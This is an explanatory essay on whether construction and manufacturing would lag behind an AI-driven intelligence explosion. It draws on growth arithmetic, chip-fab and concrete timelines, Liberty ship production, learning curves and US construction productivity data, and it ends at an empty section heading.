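# Would the physical economy escape an intelligence explosion? Construction, manufacturing and the prospect of AI-driven abundance

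## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI. Better systems do better research, which produces still better systems, and each round can be short because the work consists of writing software and running experiments on computers. Some people who expect this also expect the rest of the economy to follow at a similar pace. Others, including many economists, doubt it. A house or a power line takes months or years to build, and there is a limit to how much extra thinking can shorten that time. In their view, construction, manufacturing and other physical production would lag behind the digital world, human workers would remain necessary, and material abundance would arrive slowly or only through better production engineering.

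The contrasting idea is an industrial explosion, a rapid rise in physical output that occurs when automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explain why this has not happened so far. Machines have always needed people to work alongside them, so an economy that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of workers, and further machines add little output. If AI could control robots well enough to replace almost all skilled human labour, that limit would disappear. Industry could then mine materials, make parts and build more factories without needing a larger human workforce.

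### Physical capital, productivity and output

The physical economy is the part of the economy that extracts, makes, moves, builds and maintains material things. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu instead divide production into a "physical" and an "intelligence" sector. Their physical sector includes any work that someone must do in person, so it covers surgery and classroom teaching as well as bricklaying. Their intelligence sector includes anything a person could do over a network connection. A finding about their physical sector is therefore partly about nurses and teachers, and does not apply directly to cement works.

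Physical capital means the machines, buildings, vehicles and infrastructure used in production. It excludes money and any materials that production uses up, such as the cement that goes through a cement mixer. The US government keeps tables of the equipment and structures that each industry holds, and Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, describes their range as running "from machine tools to chip fabs", the plants that make computer chips. Robots and the chips that control them are also physical capital. Much of the argument depends on this classification, because factories cannot produce workers but could produce robots that do workers' jobs.

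Productivity is output per unit of input. If a crew that used to frame a house in ten days now does it in five, its labour productivity has doubled. Economists also use a broader measure, total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital combined. It rises when better methods or better machines get more out of the same resources. A firm that doubles its output by adding an identical factory and workforce has not changed its productivity.

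Growth at the technological frontier normally needs new ideas, because the workforce grows slowly and each worker can use only so many machines. An economy that manufactures its own workers could grow just by making more of the workers and machines it already has. Binder assumes no new technology in the main calculation. Output per human hour would rise sharply in such an economy even though factories still used today's methods, because total output would grow while the number of humans stayed the same.

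Physical output can grow faster than gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's size. GDP adds up goods and services at their prices, and prices fall when something becomes easy to make. Agriculture is the standard example. American farms became so productive, and demand for food grew so little in response, that farming's share of US GDP fell below one percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this case to separate physical expansion from GDP growth, and Binder likewise counts physical output without converting it into GDP. An economist who forecasts modest GDP growth and an engineer who forecasts an enormous rise in steel and solar panels may therefore disagree less than their figures suggest.

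### From growth rates to doubling times

Writers on this subject move back and forth between growth rates and doubling times, and the conversion is short. If output starts at Y₀ and grows at a continuous rate g per year, then after t years it stands at Y₀ × e^(gt), where e is the constant 2.718. Output has doubled when e^(gt) equals 2, which happens when gt equals the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. So

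doubling time in years = 0.69 / g.

A rate of 0.03 per year, or about 3 percent, gives 0.69 / 0.03 = 23 years. A rate of 0.69 gives one year.

| Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 35 years | 1.2 times |
| 0.03 | 23 years | 1.35 times |
| 0.07 | 10 years | 2 times |
| 0.35 | 2 years | about 32 times |
| 0.69 | 1 year | about 1,000 times |

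The top row is roughly the growth people are used to. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) reports that US growth has held at about 2 percent a year for 150 years. That amounts to a little over four doublings, or a twentyfold rise. At the rate in the bottom row, the same rise would take less than four and a half years.

A continuous growth rate of 0.69 raises output by 100 percent over a year, not 69 percent, because the growth compounds within the year. At 2 or 3 percent the difference is too small to notice. The word "explosion" covers both growth at a high but steady rate and growth whose rate keeps rising. Doublings take equally long when the rate is steady and get shorter when it rises. If the first doubling took one year and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). This is what economists mean when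 they write that a model reaches infinite income in finite time. No real economy could do this, because it would run out of something it needs first.

### Digital work in late 2026

The case for a lagging physical economy contrasts it with rapid progress in intellectual work, and that progress is now easy to document. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each logical step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that a group of independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid.

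Two days before that announcement, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI released figures on how much of its own research AI does. In October its agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The gains are uneven. The agents still failed at three quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in serving models to users, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

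Agents also run for far longer than the people who direct them. In September OpenAI reported 3.1 days of agent work for every human workday. But eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that OpenAI has not shown a matching rise in scientific output. It adds that OpenAI's researchers also had much more computing power, and that people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

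All of this work takes place inside computers, where fast progress is most likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted that AI would speed up mathematics and computer science most, and would do less for fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence about which problems AI can solve by reasoning, but hardly any evidence about how quickly anyone can pour a foundation.

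Numbers for the other side of the contrast are scarcer and easier to misread. Kording writes in *Intelligence saturation* that the price of using a language model halves roughly every six months, which by the formula above is a rate of about 1.4 per year. The number of robots in the world last took six years to double, a rate of about 0.12 per year, according to Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. These figures suggest a gap of more than ten to one, but they compare a price with a count of machines, and the count depends on how many robots firms have wanted to buy. *The Industrial Explosion* also compares how fast the technologies improve. The computation that a dollar's worth of AI chips can perform doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency in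 a year or less. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. By this measure the physical side is still slower, but by a much smaller margin.

### Four claims that travel together

The statement that the physical economy would escape an intelligence explosion can mean any of the following:

- Physical production speeds up later than digital work.
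- Physical production speeds up less than digital work.
- Slow physical production holds down the growth of the whole economy.
- Physical production keeps human labour needed for good.

People often argue for one of these and conclude another. They are separate claims, and evidence for one can leave the next untouched.

The least disputed claim is that physical production will speed up later than cognitive work. Forethought, which expects an industrial explosion, agrees and gives three reasons. The most important cognitive tasks, above all AI research, cover a narrower range than physical tasks do. AI systems can learn from the documents and meeting notes that office work produces, whereas data on physical work is expensive to gather. Virtual tasks also avoid the difficulty of handling real objects in real places. The relevant evidence is which physical jobs robots can do now and how fast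 that list is growing.

Whether physical production speeds up *less* than software depends on how long each takes to expand. A developer that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies of it at once. A firm that had designed a perfect humanoid robot would need years to produce its first few million, and a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train. So the claim looks sound, at least for the early stages. But it is weaker than it sounds, because it only compares physical production with software. Physical output could double every year, rather than about every 23 years as it would at 3 percent growth, and still trail far behind AI.

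Whether slow physical work holds back the rest of the economy depends on how the slow and fast parts combine. If architects' drawings became free and instant, the number of new houses would barely change, because a drawing cannot replace a roof. But the shortage of houses would limit total output less if people were content to spend their money on virtual goods instead. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input replaces another. When it is below 1, plenty of one input cannot make up for a lack of the other. Jones notes that nobody is 100 million times more productive than in the 1970s, even though a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had to work with then. Showing that physical work is holding back the economy therefore requires estimates of how readily firms and households switch between inputs or goods, in addition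 to construction schedules.

The claim that human labour will still be needed depends on whether the economy reaches full automation, meaning that machines can do every task in production, including physical ones, at competitive cost. This is separate from how fast production runs. Concrete hardens no faster for robots than for people, so a building site could employ nobody and still be slow. Production could also be fast while some jobs still go to people. Binder expects physical output to double about yearly once machines do the work, but allows that people may still want other people to mind their children or sing to them.

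Physical production could therefore speed up later than digital work, and human labour could still be displaced. Forethought describes this sequence. In the first phase, while robots are still too few or too clumsy, output rises through AI-directed human labour, meaning people doing physical work under detailed, real-time guidance from AI. Many people move into manual jobs because AI has taken over their desk work. Robots then replace them. Someone who looked at the labour market during the first phase would see strong demand for manual workers and could easily mistake this for proof that the demand would last.

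### The main positions

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti are the leading proponents of the weak-link view. A weak link is a task that is essential to production but improves slowly, so it limits total output. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) conclude that automation will make growth accelerate, but that the acceleration will be "remarkably slow" because people, who improve slowly, still perform some of the tasks. But in the more aggressive of their two scenarios, growth explodes once machines have taken over the last weak links.

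Kording and Marinescu argue that the benefits of added intelligence level off, or "saturate", as long as the physical means of production stay fixed. In Penn Today, Kording gives the example of restacking a table of books. A cleverer person might do it faster, but hands can move only so quickly. Their model assumes that AI can take over all disembodied work but that replacing people in physical work is considerably harder. The model can show what follows from that assumption, but it is not evidence that robots will fail.

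Davidson and Hadshar, of Forethought, expect an industrial explosion to follow the intelligence explosion. It would be slower at first but could eventually become extremely fast. They call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates a similar early pace from official data on what American industries buy from one another.

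Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint on growth. The two camps also ask different questions. Binder starts from AI that can already do the cognitive work people do, infers that it could run robots as well, and asks how fast industry could then expand. Jones and Tonetti ask how long the economy will take to hand its tasks over to machines. A long, slow approach to full automation followed by very fast growth would be consistent with both answers. The remaining disagreement is over how long that approach takes, which depends largely on what makes physical work slow.

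## Why building things takes longer than running software

Friction is anything that makes physical work take time and that more thinking does not remove. Concrete has to harden, parts have to reach the site, machines break down, and officials have to approve the plans. These delays last from days to years, and a very capable AI could shorten some far more than others.

### Copying machines and waiting for materials

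Running another copy of a trained AI model requires only spare chips. Aivo Vaske writes in *Bits move fast, atoms much more slowly*, an opinion piece for the Estonian broadcaster ERR, that building another excavator takes steel, copper, semiconductors and a factory. According to Forethought, manufacturers had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by mid-2025, and solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was strong. At that pace, going from 100,000 robots to 10 million would take 13 years. Robot makers could go faster by taking over existing factories, but even if they doubled every six months, they would need more than three years.

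Each round of improvement also takes longer than in software. Training an AI system takes months. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) reports that the 635 chip plants, or fabs, built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. This longer cycle is one reason Forethought expects an industrial explosion to be slower than an intelligence explosion.

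Chemistry causes other delays. Concrete hardens through hydration, a reaction between cement and water, and gains most of its strength in the first month, according to the American Cement Association's *Cement and Concrete*. Engineers customarily test strength at 28 days, but the National Precast Concrete Association calls the 28-day rule a myth. Depending on the mix, a designer can specify the required strength at one, seven or 56 days.

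Meta's *AI for American-Produced Cement and Concrete* (2026) describes a concrete mix, designed with the help of an AI model, that reached full structural strength 43 percent faster than the original formula. The company used it in part of a data centre in Minnesota. Even if that means 43 percent fewer days, a 28-day wait would still last 16 days. The work also involved laboratory tests of more than 100 recipes, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Garg's AI-optimized concrete in datacenter construction collaboration wins Project of the Year*.

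For a model of how fast industry could grow, Binder, in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026), collected the time that various products take to make:

| Product | Time to make |
|---|---|
| Steel | 3 days |
| Cement, aluminium | 1 week |
| Precast concrete | 2 weeks of curing |
| Advanced computer chips | 90 days |
| Power transformer | 3 months |
| Airframe | 9 to 12 months |
| Ship's hull | 12 months |

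These figures leave out queues. A buyer may wait years for a transformer that takes three months to make, because other customers ordered first. Binder assumes AI could cut most production cycles to a third of their present length, with much smaller savings in farming and forestry. Some steps have a minimum duration that better scheduling can't shorten. A new furnace lining has to dry and cure slowly, over days or weeks, because trapped water would turn to steam and crack it. Binder also leaves the curing time of concrete unchanged, which looks too cautious given Meta's result.

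A long process time does not by itself limit physical throughput, the quantity of goods completed per unit of time. A fab that takes 90 days to process a silicon wafer starts new wafers every day, so after the first 90 days it also finishes wafers every day. The wait causes delays when a factory cannot open until one machine arrives, or when engineers need the result of one batch before they can plan the next.

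### Transport, sites, tests and data

The machines that print the finest features on chips use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. VerWey reports that one machine fills 40 freight containers, which travel on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Assembly takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation in the fab, according to *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, a post by an engineer who builds AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States. Heavy, cheap goods go by sea, and a cargo ship at 20 knots needs 11 days to cover 10,000 kilometres, however good the planning. AI could still reduce the time cargo spends waiting in ports and depots, and Binder assumes it would shorten shipping times by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the mode of transport.

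Building sites differ from one another and change with the weather, which is one reason construction has not matched the productivity gains of factories. Concrete hardens faster in warm weather, for example, so the same slab can be ready sooner in July than in January. The US Federal Highway Administration prefers to estimate the strength of the concrete in place, and describes a method that uses the concrete's temperature record from the first 14 days. A crew that knows when its slab is strong enough doesn't have to wait for a fixed date, so better information removes part of the delay without changing how the concrete hardens.

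Breakdowns can delay production by weeks. When the Texas power grid failed in February 2021, several chip factories shut down, and Samsung alone lost more than $270 million.

Tests are harder to shorten, because some faults appear only with time. Fab operators run new equipment for weeks or months to find them. They also need one to two years to raise the yield, the share of chips that work, on a leading-edge process. The Samsung engineer says simulation cannot yet replace this work, because a chip goes through thousands of steps and a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350. Other defects appear only at full production, when the plant runs a thousand wafers a day. A fab can try many variations at once, but if each round depends on the results of the last and a wafer takes 90 days, the fab can complete only four rounds a year.

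From this the engineer concludes that AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth of chip manufacturing from 7 percent a year to only about 8.4 to 9.1 percent over the next two or three years. The engineer calls this estimate ultimately a guess, and does not say how much of the time spent raising yields goes to running wafers and how much to analysing them. The benefit of faster analysis depends on that split.

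AI also has little data on many practical tasks. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most tasks the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the task. Programming is an exception because the text is the work itself. One supplier of training exercises for AI models says each exercise takes one engineer a week and is meant to fix a single observed failure. Reed doubts that simulation can fill the gap, since an AI that has never done a task cannot tell whether its simulation of it is accurate. The missing records would have to come from using AI in the real economy, so they would accumulate only as fast as real events happen.

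Reed admits that the argument is partly a guess, and it covers negotiation and politics as much as physical work. Data on physical work could plausibly be collected quickly. Forethought suggests that manual workers could wear cameras and microphones during the phase of AI-directed human labour. Millions of them would produce an enormous record of physical tasks within months. That record could also help to train robots, but it would not show whether a new type of bearing lasts ten years.

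### Permits and the chip-plant record

A chip fab takes 38 months to build in the United States and 19 in Taiwan, according to figures from Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on close to 300 fabs, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. American builders start construction in month 14 and take 24 months to finish, while Taiwanese builders start in month 6 and take 13.

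Of the 19 extra months in the United States, 8 come before construction starts, during permitting and early design, and 11 come afterwards. Taiwanese crews, unlike American ones, build around the clock. Experience also speeds up the work. Exyte executive Herbert Blaschitz told an industry conference that Taiwanese drawings omit half of what Western ones contain because the builders already know what to do, according to Semiconductor Digest.

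VerWey puts more weight on regulation. The average American fab took 665 days to build in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s, while the Chinese average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. But these counts begin when construction begins, so approvals required before then cannot explain the American rise. Over the same period, the number of new American fabs fell from 55 to 22 per decade, which left builders with less practice.

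### What faster design saves

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. The same arithmetic applies to a building project. Let p be the share of the original time that a change affects, and s the factor by which that part gets faster. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

A plant might need 6 months of design, 6 of permits, 10 of building and 2 of commissioning, when engineers test the plant and bring it into operation. Design is a quarter of the 24 months, so p = 0.25. If AI makes design instant, p/s falls to zero and the speed-up is 1/0.75, or 1.33. If AI makes design ten times faster, the speed-up is 1.29, so speeding up design further adds almost nothing. Larger savings have to come from permits, building and commissioning.

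| Change | Design | Permits | Building | Commissioning | Total months | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 24 | 1.00 |
| Instant design | 0 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 18 | 1.33 |
| Instant design, one-month permits | 0 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 13 | 1.85 |
| Instant design, building time halved | 0 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 13 | 1.85 |
| All of these | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 3.00 |

The calculation assumes that each stage starts only after the previous one ends. If the owner can apply for permits while the designers work, the original project takes 18 months, and instant design saves no time unless permitting also gets faster.

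The formula also assumes that better design doesn't change the other stages, so it can understate AI's effect. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* promotes "virtual commissioning", in which engineers build a detailed digital model of a plant and look for problems before anyone pours concrete. A clash between two pipes takes minutes to fix in the model and perhaps weeks on site. AI that spent the equivalent of a thousand engineer-years on the drawings might therefore shorten building and commissioning too. Exyte sells this service, and the benefits it reports from a large German fab are savings in energy and running costs, so how much building time the method saves remains uncertain.

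### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amdahl's formula takes the stages of a project as given. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a more general way to think about the limits of intelligence in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He suggested treating intelligence as economists treat labour or capital, by considering its marginal return, which is the extra output from one more unit. An air force that is short of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. For intelligence, this means asking how much being smarter helps with a task and over what period.

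Amodei lists five things that can limit the return:

- the speed of the outside world
- missing data
- systems too chaotic to predict
- human constraints such as laws and habits
- the laws of physics

The essay is mainly about medicine, poverty and government and does not cover manufacturing, but the same limits apply there. More intelligence does not help a crew waiting for a concrete slab to harden, though it helps a chemist a good deal in choosing the next mix.

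The return to intelligence also changes with time. Greater intelligence would not give physicists the data they lack to choose between their theories, but it might help them build a larger particle accelerator sooner. Amodei expects other factors to limit AI severely at first, but thinks AI will find ways around more and more of them, though never around physical law. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter doubted that anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. Amodei's long-run view is close to that, so the dispute is mostly about how long the workarounds take. The essay offers no method for estimating this in industry.

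### Rules, and places that might relax them

A year earlier, the economist Eli Dourado had made a more pessimistic case in *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), which goes through large parts of the American economy and finds that in most of them the main obstacle is political. Land-use policy drives the cost of housing in big cities. Anyone who wants to build a solar farm on federal land, a pipeline or a transmission line faces years of delay, public opposition and lawsuits. In transport, the government then in office opposed smaller crews on cargo trains, and supersonic flight over the country had been illegal for 50 years. Computers and the internet had not removed these obstacles, and Dourado saw no reason why AI would.

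Dourado's evidence is weaker on construction. Dourado dismisses construction robots in one sentence, out of scepticism about expensive machinery, which is a judgement about technology. Dourado also recalls wrongly dismissing online video because of a slow modem, but adds that it would have been right to predict that video would do little for economic growth.

Binder replies that rules differ from place to place. If one US state keeps the robots out, the factories and their profits go to states that allow them. If the United States holds back and China does not, China ends up with a far larger industrial base. Binder concludes that regulation would slow an industrial explosion but would be unlikely to stop it, because some government would always allow it. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes might have a structural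 advantage in such a race.

Governments do compete for industry by offering lenient rules. The *World Investment Report 2019* from UNCTAD, a United Nations agency, counted nearly 5,400 special economic zones, areas with lighter rules or taxes for business, and more than 1,000 of them were less than five years old. It also found that the zones' effect was often mixed, so lenient rules do not guarantee that industry comes. Chip-making has proved mobile, though. Foreign companies such as Samsung and TSMC own most of the large advanced chip factories in China.

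But competition between places works only for things that can be built elsewhere. A robot factory can go to Texas or Malaysia, but housing for San Francisco has to be in San Francisco, and a power line has to cross the land between the generator and the customer. Most of Dourado's examples are fixed in place like this. Binder's reply is therefore strong for factories and machinery but weak for homes and railways, and a country could have enormous industrial output and still be short of housing.

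### How hard would a particular technology be?

Arguments about friction rarely produce an estimate for a specific technology. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but almost nobody has worked out how difficult particular technologies would be for such an AI to build. Epoch AI proposes that researchers choose one technology, define it precisely, state how many AI workers there are and what machines they control, and then estimate the time or resources needed. It could think of only one public example, Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which an economy with plenty of robot labour could double in a matter of weeks. The Samsung engineer's post takes a similar approach, but its final estimate is a guess.

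One objection is that such exercises are too speculative. Epoch AI responds with the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch AI concedes that it chose a successful prediction. The example also shows a limit of the method, since Tsiolkovsky's calculation established that space travel was possible but not when it would happen.

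Another objection is that nobody can model a mind far cleverer than ours. Epoch AI suggests considering a billion AIs that only match top human experts. If they could build something within a few years, cleverer ones could too. But their failure would not show that cleverer AIs would also fail, because a cleverer AI might find a method that the experts missed.

### Physics, equipment and institutions

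The delays fall into three groups, according to what would have to change to shorten them. In the first group, physics sets how long a given cement takes to hydrate, how much energy a ship needs to go faster, and how long equipment must run before a slow fault appears. These limits are fixed for a given material or design, but a different one may avoid them. In the cases above, they account for days, weeks or a few months.

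Institutions set permit times, land-use rules, night-work restrictions and the customary 28-day wait for concrete strength tests. These delay some projects by years, and a government or a client could remove many of them immediately. Some exist for good reasons. VerWey notes that permits protect the environment and neighbouring communities, which companies do not always have an incentive to protect. AI can prepare an application in an hour, but people who live next to the site may still object.

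Today's equipment accounts for the rest: the number of robot factories, the backlog of transformer orders, the months ASML takes to assemble a machine, and much of the shortage of data on physical work. These delays aren't fixed by physical law, but officials can't waive them either. Building more or better machines shortens them, but those machines have to be made in the factories that exist now.

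## Why factories became more productive and building sites did not

Output per worker in American manufacturing rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020. In construction it was lower in 2020 than in 1950, according to *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022). Both industries shape and assemble materials, so the gap needs explaining. Even an AI brilliant at engineering may not help construction much if the work is inherently hard to make more productive. If the cause is instead rules or the way firms are organised, construction might catch up quickly once those change.

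### How industrial engineers save time and labour

Industrial engineers redesign production so that it takes less time, labour and material. They start by breaking a job into steps and timing each one. Suppose a product passes through four workers, whose steps take 4, 4, 10 and 2 minutes. The line can finish only one unit every 10 minutes, because everything queues for the third worker. The firm pays for 40 worker-minutes per unit to get 20 minutes of work. The engineer can balance the line by splitting the long step between two workers, at 5 minutes each. A unit then comes off the line every 5 minutes, so output doubles with one extra worker and without anyone working faster.

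Moving goods in batches adds waiting. If 100 units go through four one-minute steps as a single batch, they take 400 minutes. If each unit moves on as soon as it is ready, the line finishes all 100 in 103 minutes.

Mistakes also accumulate along a production line. If each of 20 steps goes right 98 percent of the time, a third of the units need rework. Standard parts that fit without adjustment reduce these errors and, if volume is high enough, make specialized machines worth buying. A $1 million machine adds $10,000 to the cost of each unit if the firm makes 100 units, but only $1 if it makes a million.

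Brian Potter's book *The Origins of Efficiency* (2025) traces these methods through industrial history. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Long March of Process Efficiency and Its Discontents*, the book identifies five elements in any production process, including the method, the rate of production, and the cost of inputs and outputs. The elements affect one another, so a faster method may save no money if it needs more expensive materials or more transport.

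### Liberty ships

The American shipbuilding programme of the Second World War used most of these methods at once. Sixteen yards delivered 2,699 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a single standard design, in four years (Thompson 1999, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*). In most yards, steel plates came in on the landward side, workers welded them into large sections, and cranes lifted the sections onto the ways, the berths from which ships are launched. Crews typically laid the next keel within 24 hours of a launch.

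Welding the sections elsewhere freed the berths sooner. In 1943 the average ship took 35 days of fabrication, 40 days on the berth and 10 days of fitting out, according to Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 3*. If crews had done the fabrication on the berth too, each ship could have occupied it for 75 days, and the same berths would have launched little more than half as many ships. Each ship took 85 days in all, but the yards had almost 300 in progress at any time, so they delivered 3.4 a day that year.

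The first Liberty ship from Calship, a yard in Los Angeles, took 1.73 million labour hours. The fastest one, three years later, took 406,000, according to ATD (2005), an association for workplace trainers. The average ship of 1943 took 574,000 hours, about a third as many as Calship's first. The time from laying the keel to delivery fell from over six months for each yard's first ships to 30 days by late 1943.

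Economists long treated these gains as the classic case of learning by doing, in which workers and managers improve through practice. An earlier version of the same study, Thompson (1997), used newly available records to challenge that view. Some of the rise in output per worker at Calship came from giving each worker more equipment, and some came from worse welding, which left more of the ships with fractures serious enough to endanger their crews.

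### The learning curve

A learning curve is the regular fall in unit cost each time cumulative production doubles. Its other name, Wright's law, comes from the engineer Theodore Wright, who described the pattern in aircraft manufacturing in 1936. The formula is

unit cost = first cost × (cumulative units)^(−b).

Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the fraction by which cost falls per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). Wright's aircraft had a learning rate of 20 percent, according to *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021), so 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. At that rate, the cost halves after ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1, doublings, when the industry has made about 8.6 times as many units as at the start.

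| Fall in cost per doubling | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Growth in cumulative production |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 | about 11,700 times |
| 10% | 6.6 | 96 times |
| 20% | 3.1 | 8.6 times |
| 30% | 1.9 | 3.8 times |

If each doubling of the total number of ships built had cut Calship's labour hours per ship by 20 percent, the yard would have needed six and a half doublings, or about 90 ships, to achieve the reduction it did.

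The formula does not include time, so how long 3.1 doublings take depends on how fast production grows. If production and cumulative production both grow at 3 percent a year, the doublings take about 72 years. If both double every year, the doublings take just over three years. An industrial explosion would therefore lower costs quickly even at an ordinary learning rate, which matters for forecasts about robots.

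But this assumes that production itself causes the improvement. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) explains why that is hard to establish. Cumulative production usually grows exponentially, so if research lowers costs by a steady percentage each year, costs will follow the same curve even if making more units does nothing to reduce them. The two explanations give different forecasts only when production speeds up or slows down sharply, as it does in wartime.

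The curve is also a poor guide to the earliest stage of a technology. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies the formula to fusion plants, which have no commercial record. *Applying endogenous learning models* warns that costs generally do not follow the curve until a product is on the market, and may rise before then. One reason is that solving one problem in a new technology tends to expose others, so engineers can work for a long time with little to show for it. Potter's book makes this point in a passage that the economist Arnold Kling highlights in a review.

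Solar panels are the strongest example of the learning curve. Analysts commonly put their learning rate at about 20 percent, and the world's installed capacity grew from roughly 1 gigawatt in 2000 to more than 2,000 in 2024. At that rate, those 11 doublings would cut the price by more than 90 percent.

American homebuilding shows almost no learning. Builders needed 85 labour hours per 100 square feet of house in 1962 and need about 86.5 today, according to *Labor Productivity in Construction* (Potter, 2025). Part of the reason is that people had already built tens of millions of houses by 1962, so cumulative production has doubled only about once since then. But at a learning rate of 20 percent, even one doubling would have cut the figure to 68 hours.

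### Measuring construction productivity

Goolsbee and Syverson found that output per worker in US construction grew until the late 1960s and was about 40 percent lower in 2020 than in 1970. Total factor productivity followed a similar path. Using federal industry accounts, they measured output as price-adjusted value added, which is revenue minus the cost of materials and services bought from other firms, and counted workers as full-time equivalents.

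A fall that large suggests an error in the data, so the economists looked for one. They compared three counts of construction workers and found no sudden change around 1970. Capital per worker grew slightly faster in construction than in the economy as a whole, so builders were not short of equipment.

The price index was a more plausible source of error. From 1970, the official index of construction prices rose by 5.47 percent a year, compared with 3.37 percent for prices in general. When Goolsbee and Syverson adjusted construction output with the general index instead, productivity no longer declined but grew almost as fast as in the wider economy. If the official index overstates price rises, for example by missing improvements in quality, much of the measured decline did not happen.

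Counting buildings avoids the problem because it needs no price index. New single-family homes completed per employee fell from an average of 2.63 in the early 1990s to 2.35 in the late 2010s. Houses also got bigger, so square feet completed per employee rose, but by only 0.5 percent a year, a quarter of the rate of productivity growth for the whole economy.

*Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) extends the count of homes per worker back to 1900. For part of that period, it compares the employees of general contractors, the firms that manage building projects, with car workers.

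| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes per general-contractor employee | 0.96 (1939) | 0.98 (2022) | D’Amico and colleagues |
| Cars per car-industry employee | 4.8 (1939) | about 25 (2020) | D’Amico and colleagues |
| Single-family homes per homebuilding employee | 2.63 (1990–94) | 2.35 (2016–20) | Goolsbee and Syverson |
| Labour hours per 100 square feet of house | 85 (1962) | 86.5 (recent) | Potter |

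Floor area does not capture better insulation or wiring. Garcia and Molloy (2025), in *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction*, estimated how much such improvements could matter. In one test they priced a house with a fixed specification, down to the kitchen worktops, and its cost rose about as fast as the official index. In another they generously assumed that all houses from the 1980s were low quality and all houses from the 2010s were high quality. They concluded that hidden improvements could add at most 0.5 percentage points a year to industry-wide productivity growth. Goldman Sachs' *Why has productivity in the US construction industry stagnated* allows for a slightly larger error, with productivity falling 0.3 percent a year from 1990 to 2024 rather than the measured 1.0 percent. On either estimate productivity has been roughly flat rather than down 40 percent,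 which still leaves it far behind manufacturing.

The most recent official productivity figures vary by type of construction. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Construction Labor Productivity* (2025) reports that output per hour in 2024 rose by 6.1 percent for single-family homes and fell by 12.8 percent for apartment buildings. Productivity in road and bridge construction fell every year from 2021 to 2024. For industrial buildings such as factories, it rose by 45.7 percent in 2023 and 16 percent in 2024.

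The jump for industrial buildings is probably not a breakthrough. In 2023 output rose by almost half while hours rose by 2.6 percent, but these hours leave out subcontractors, who do much of the work on a large project. A builder that subcontracts more work can therefore appear more efficient even if nobody on the site works differently. When the bureau's economists include subcontractors, productivity growth is typically lower, often by a wide margin.

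### Sites, transport and trades

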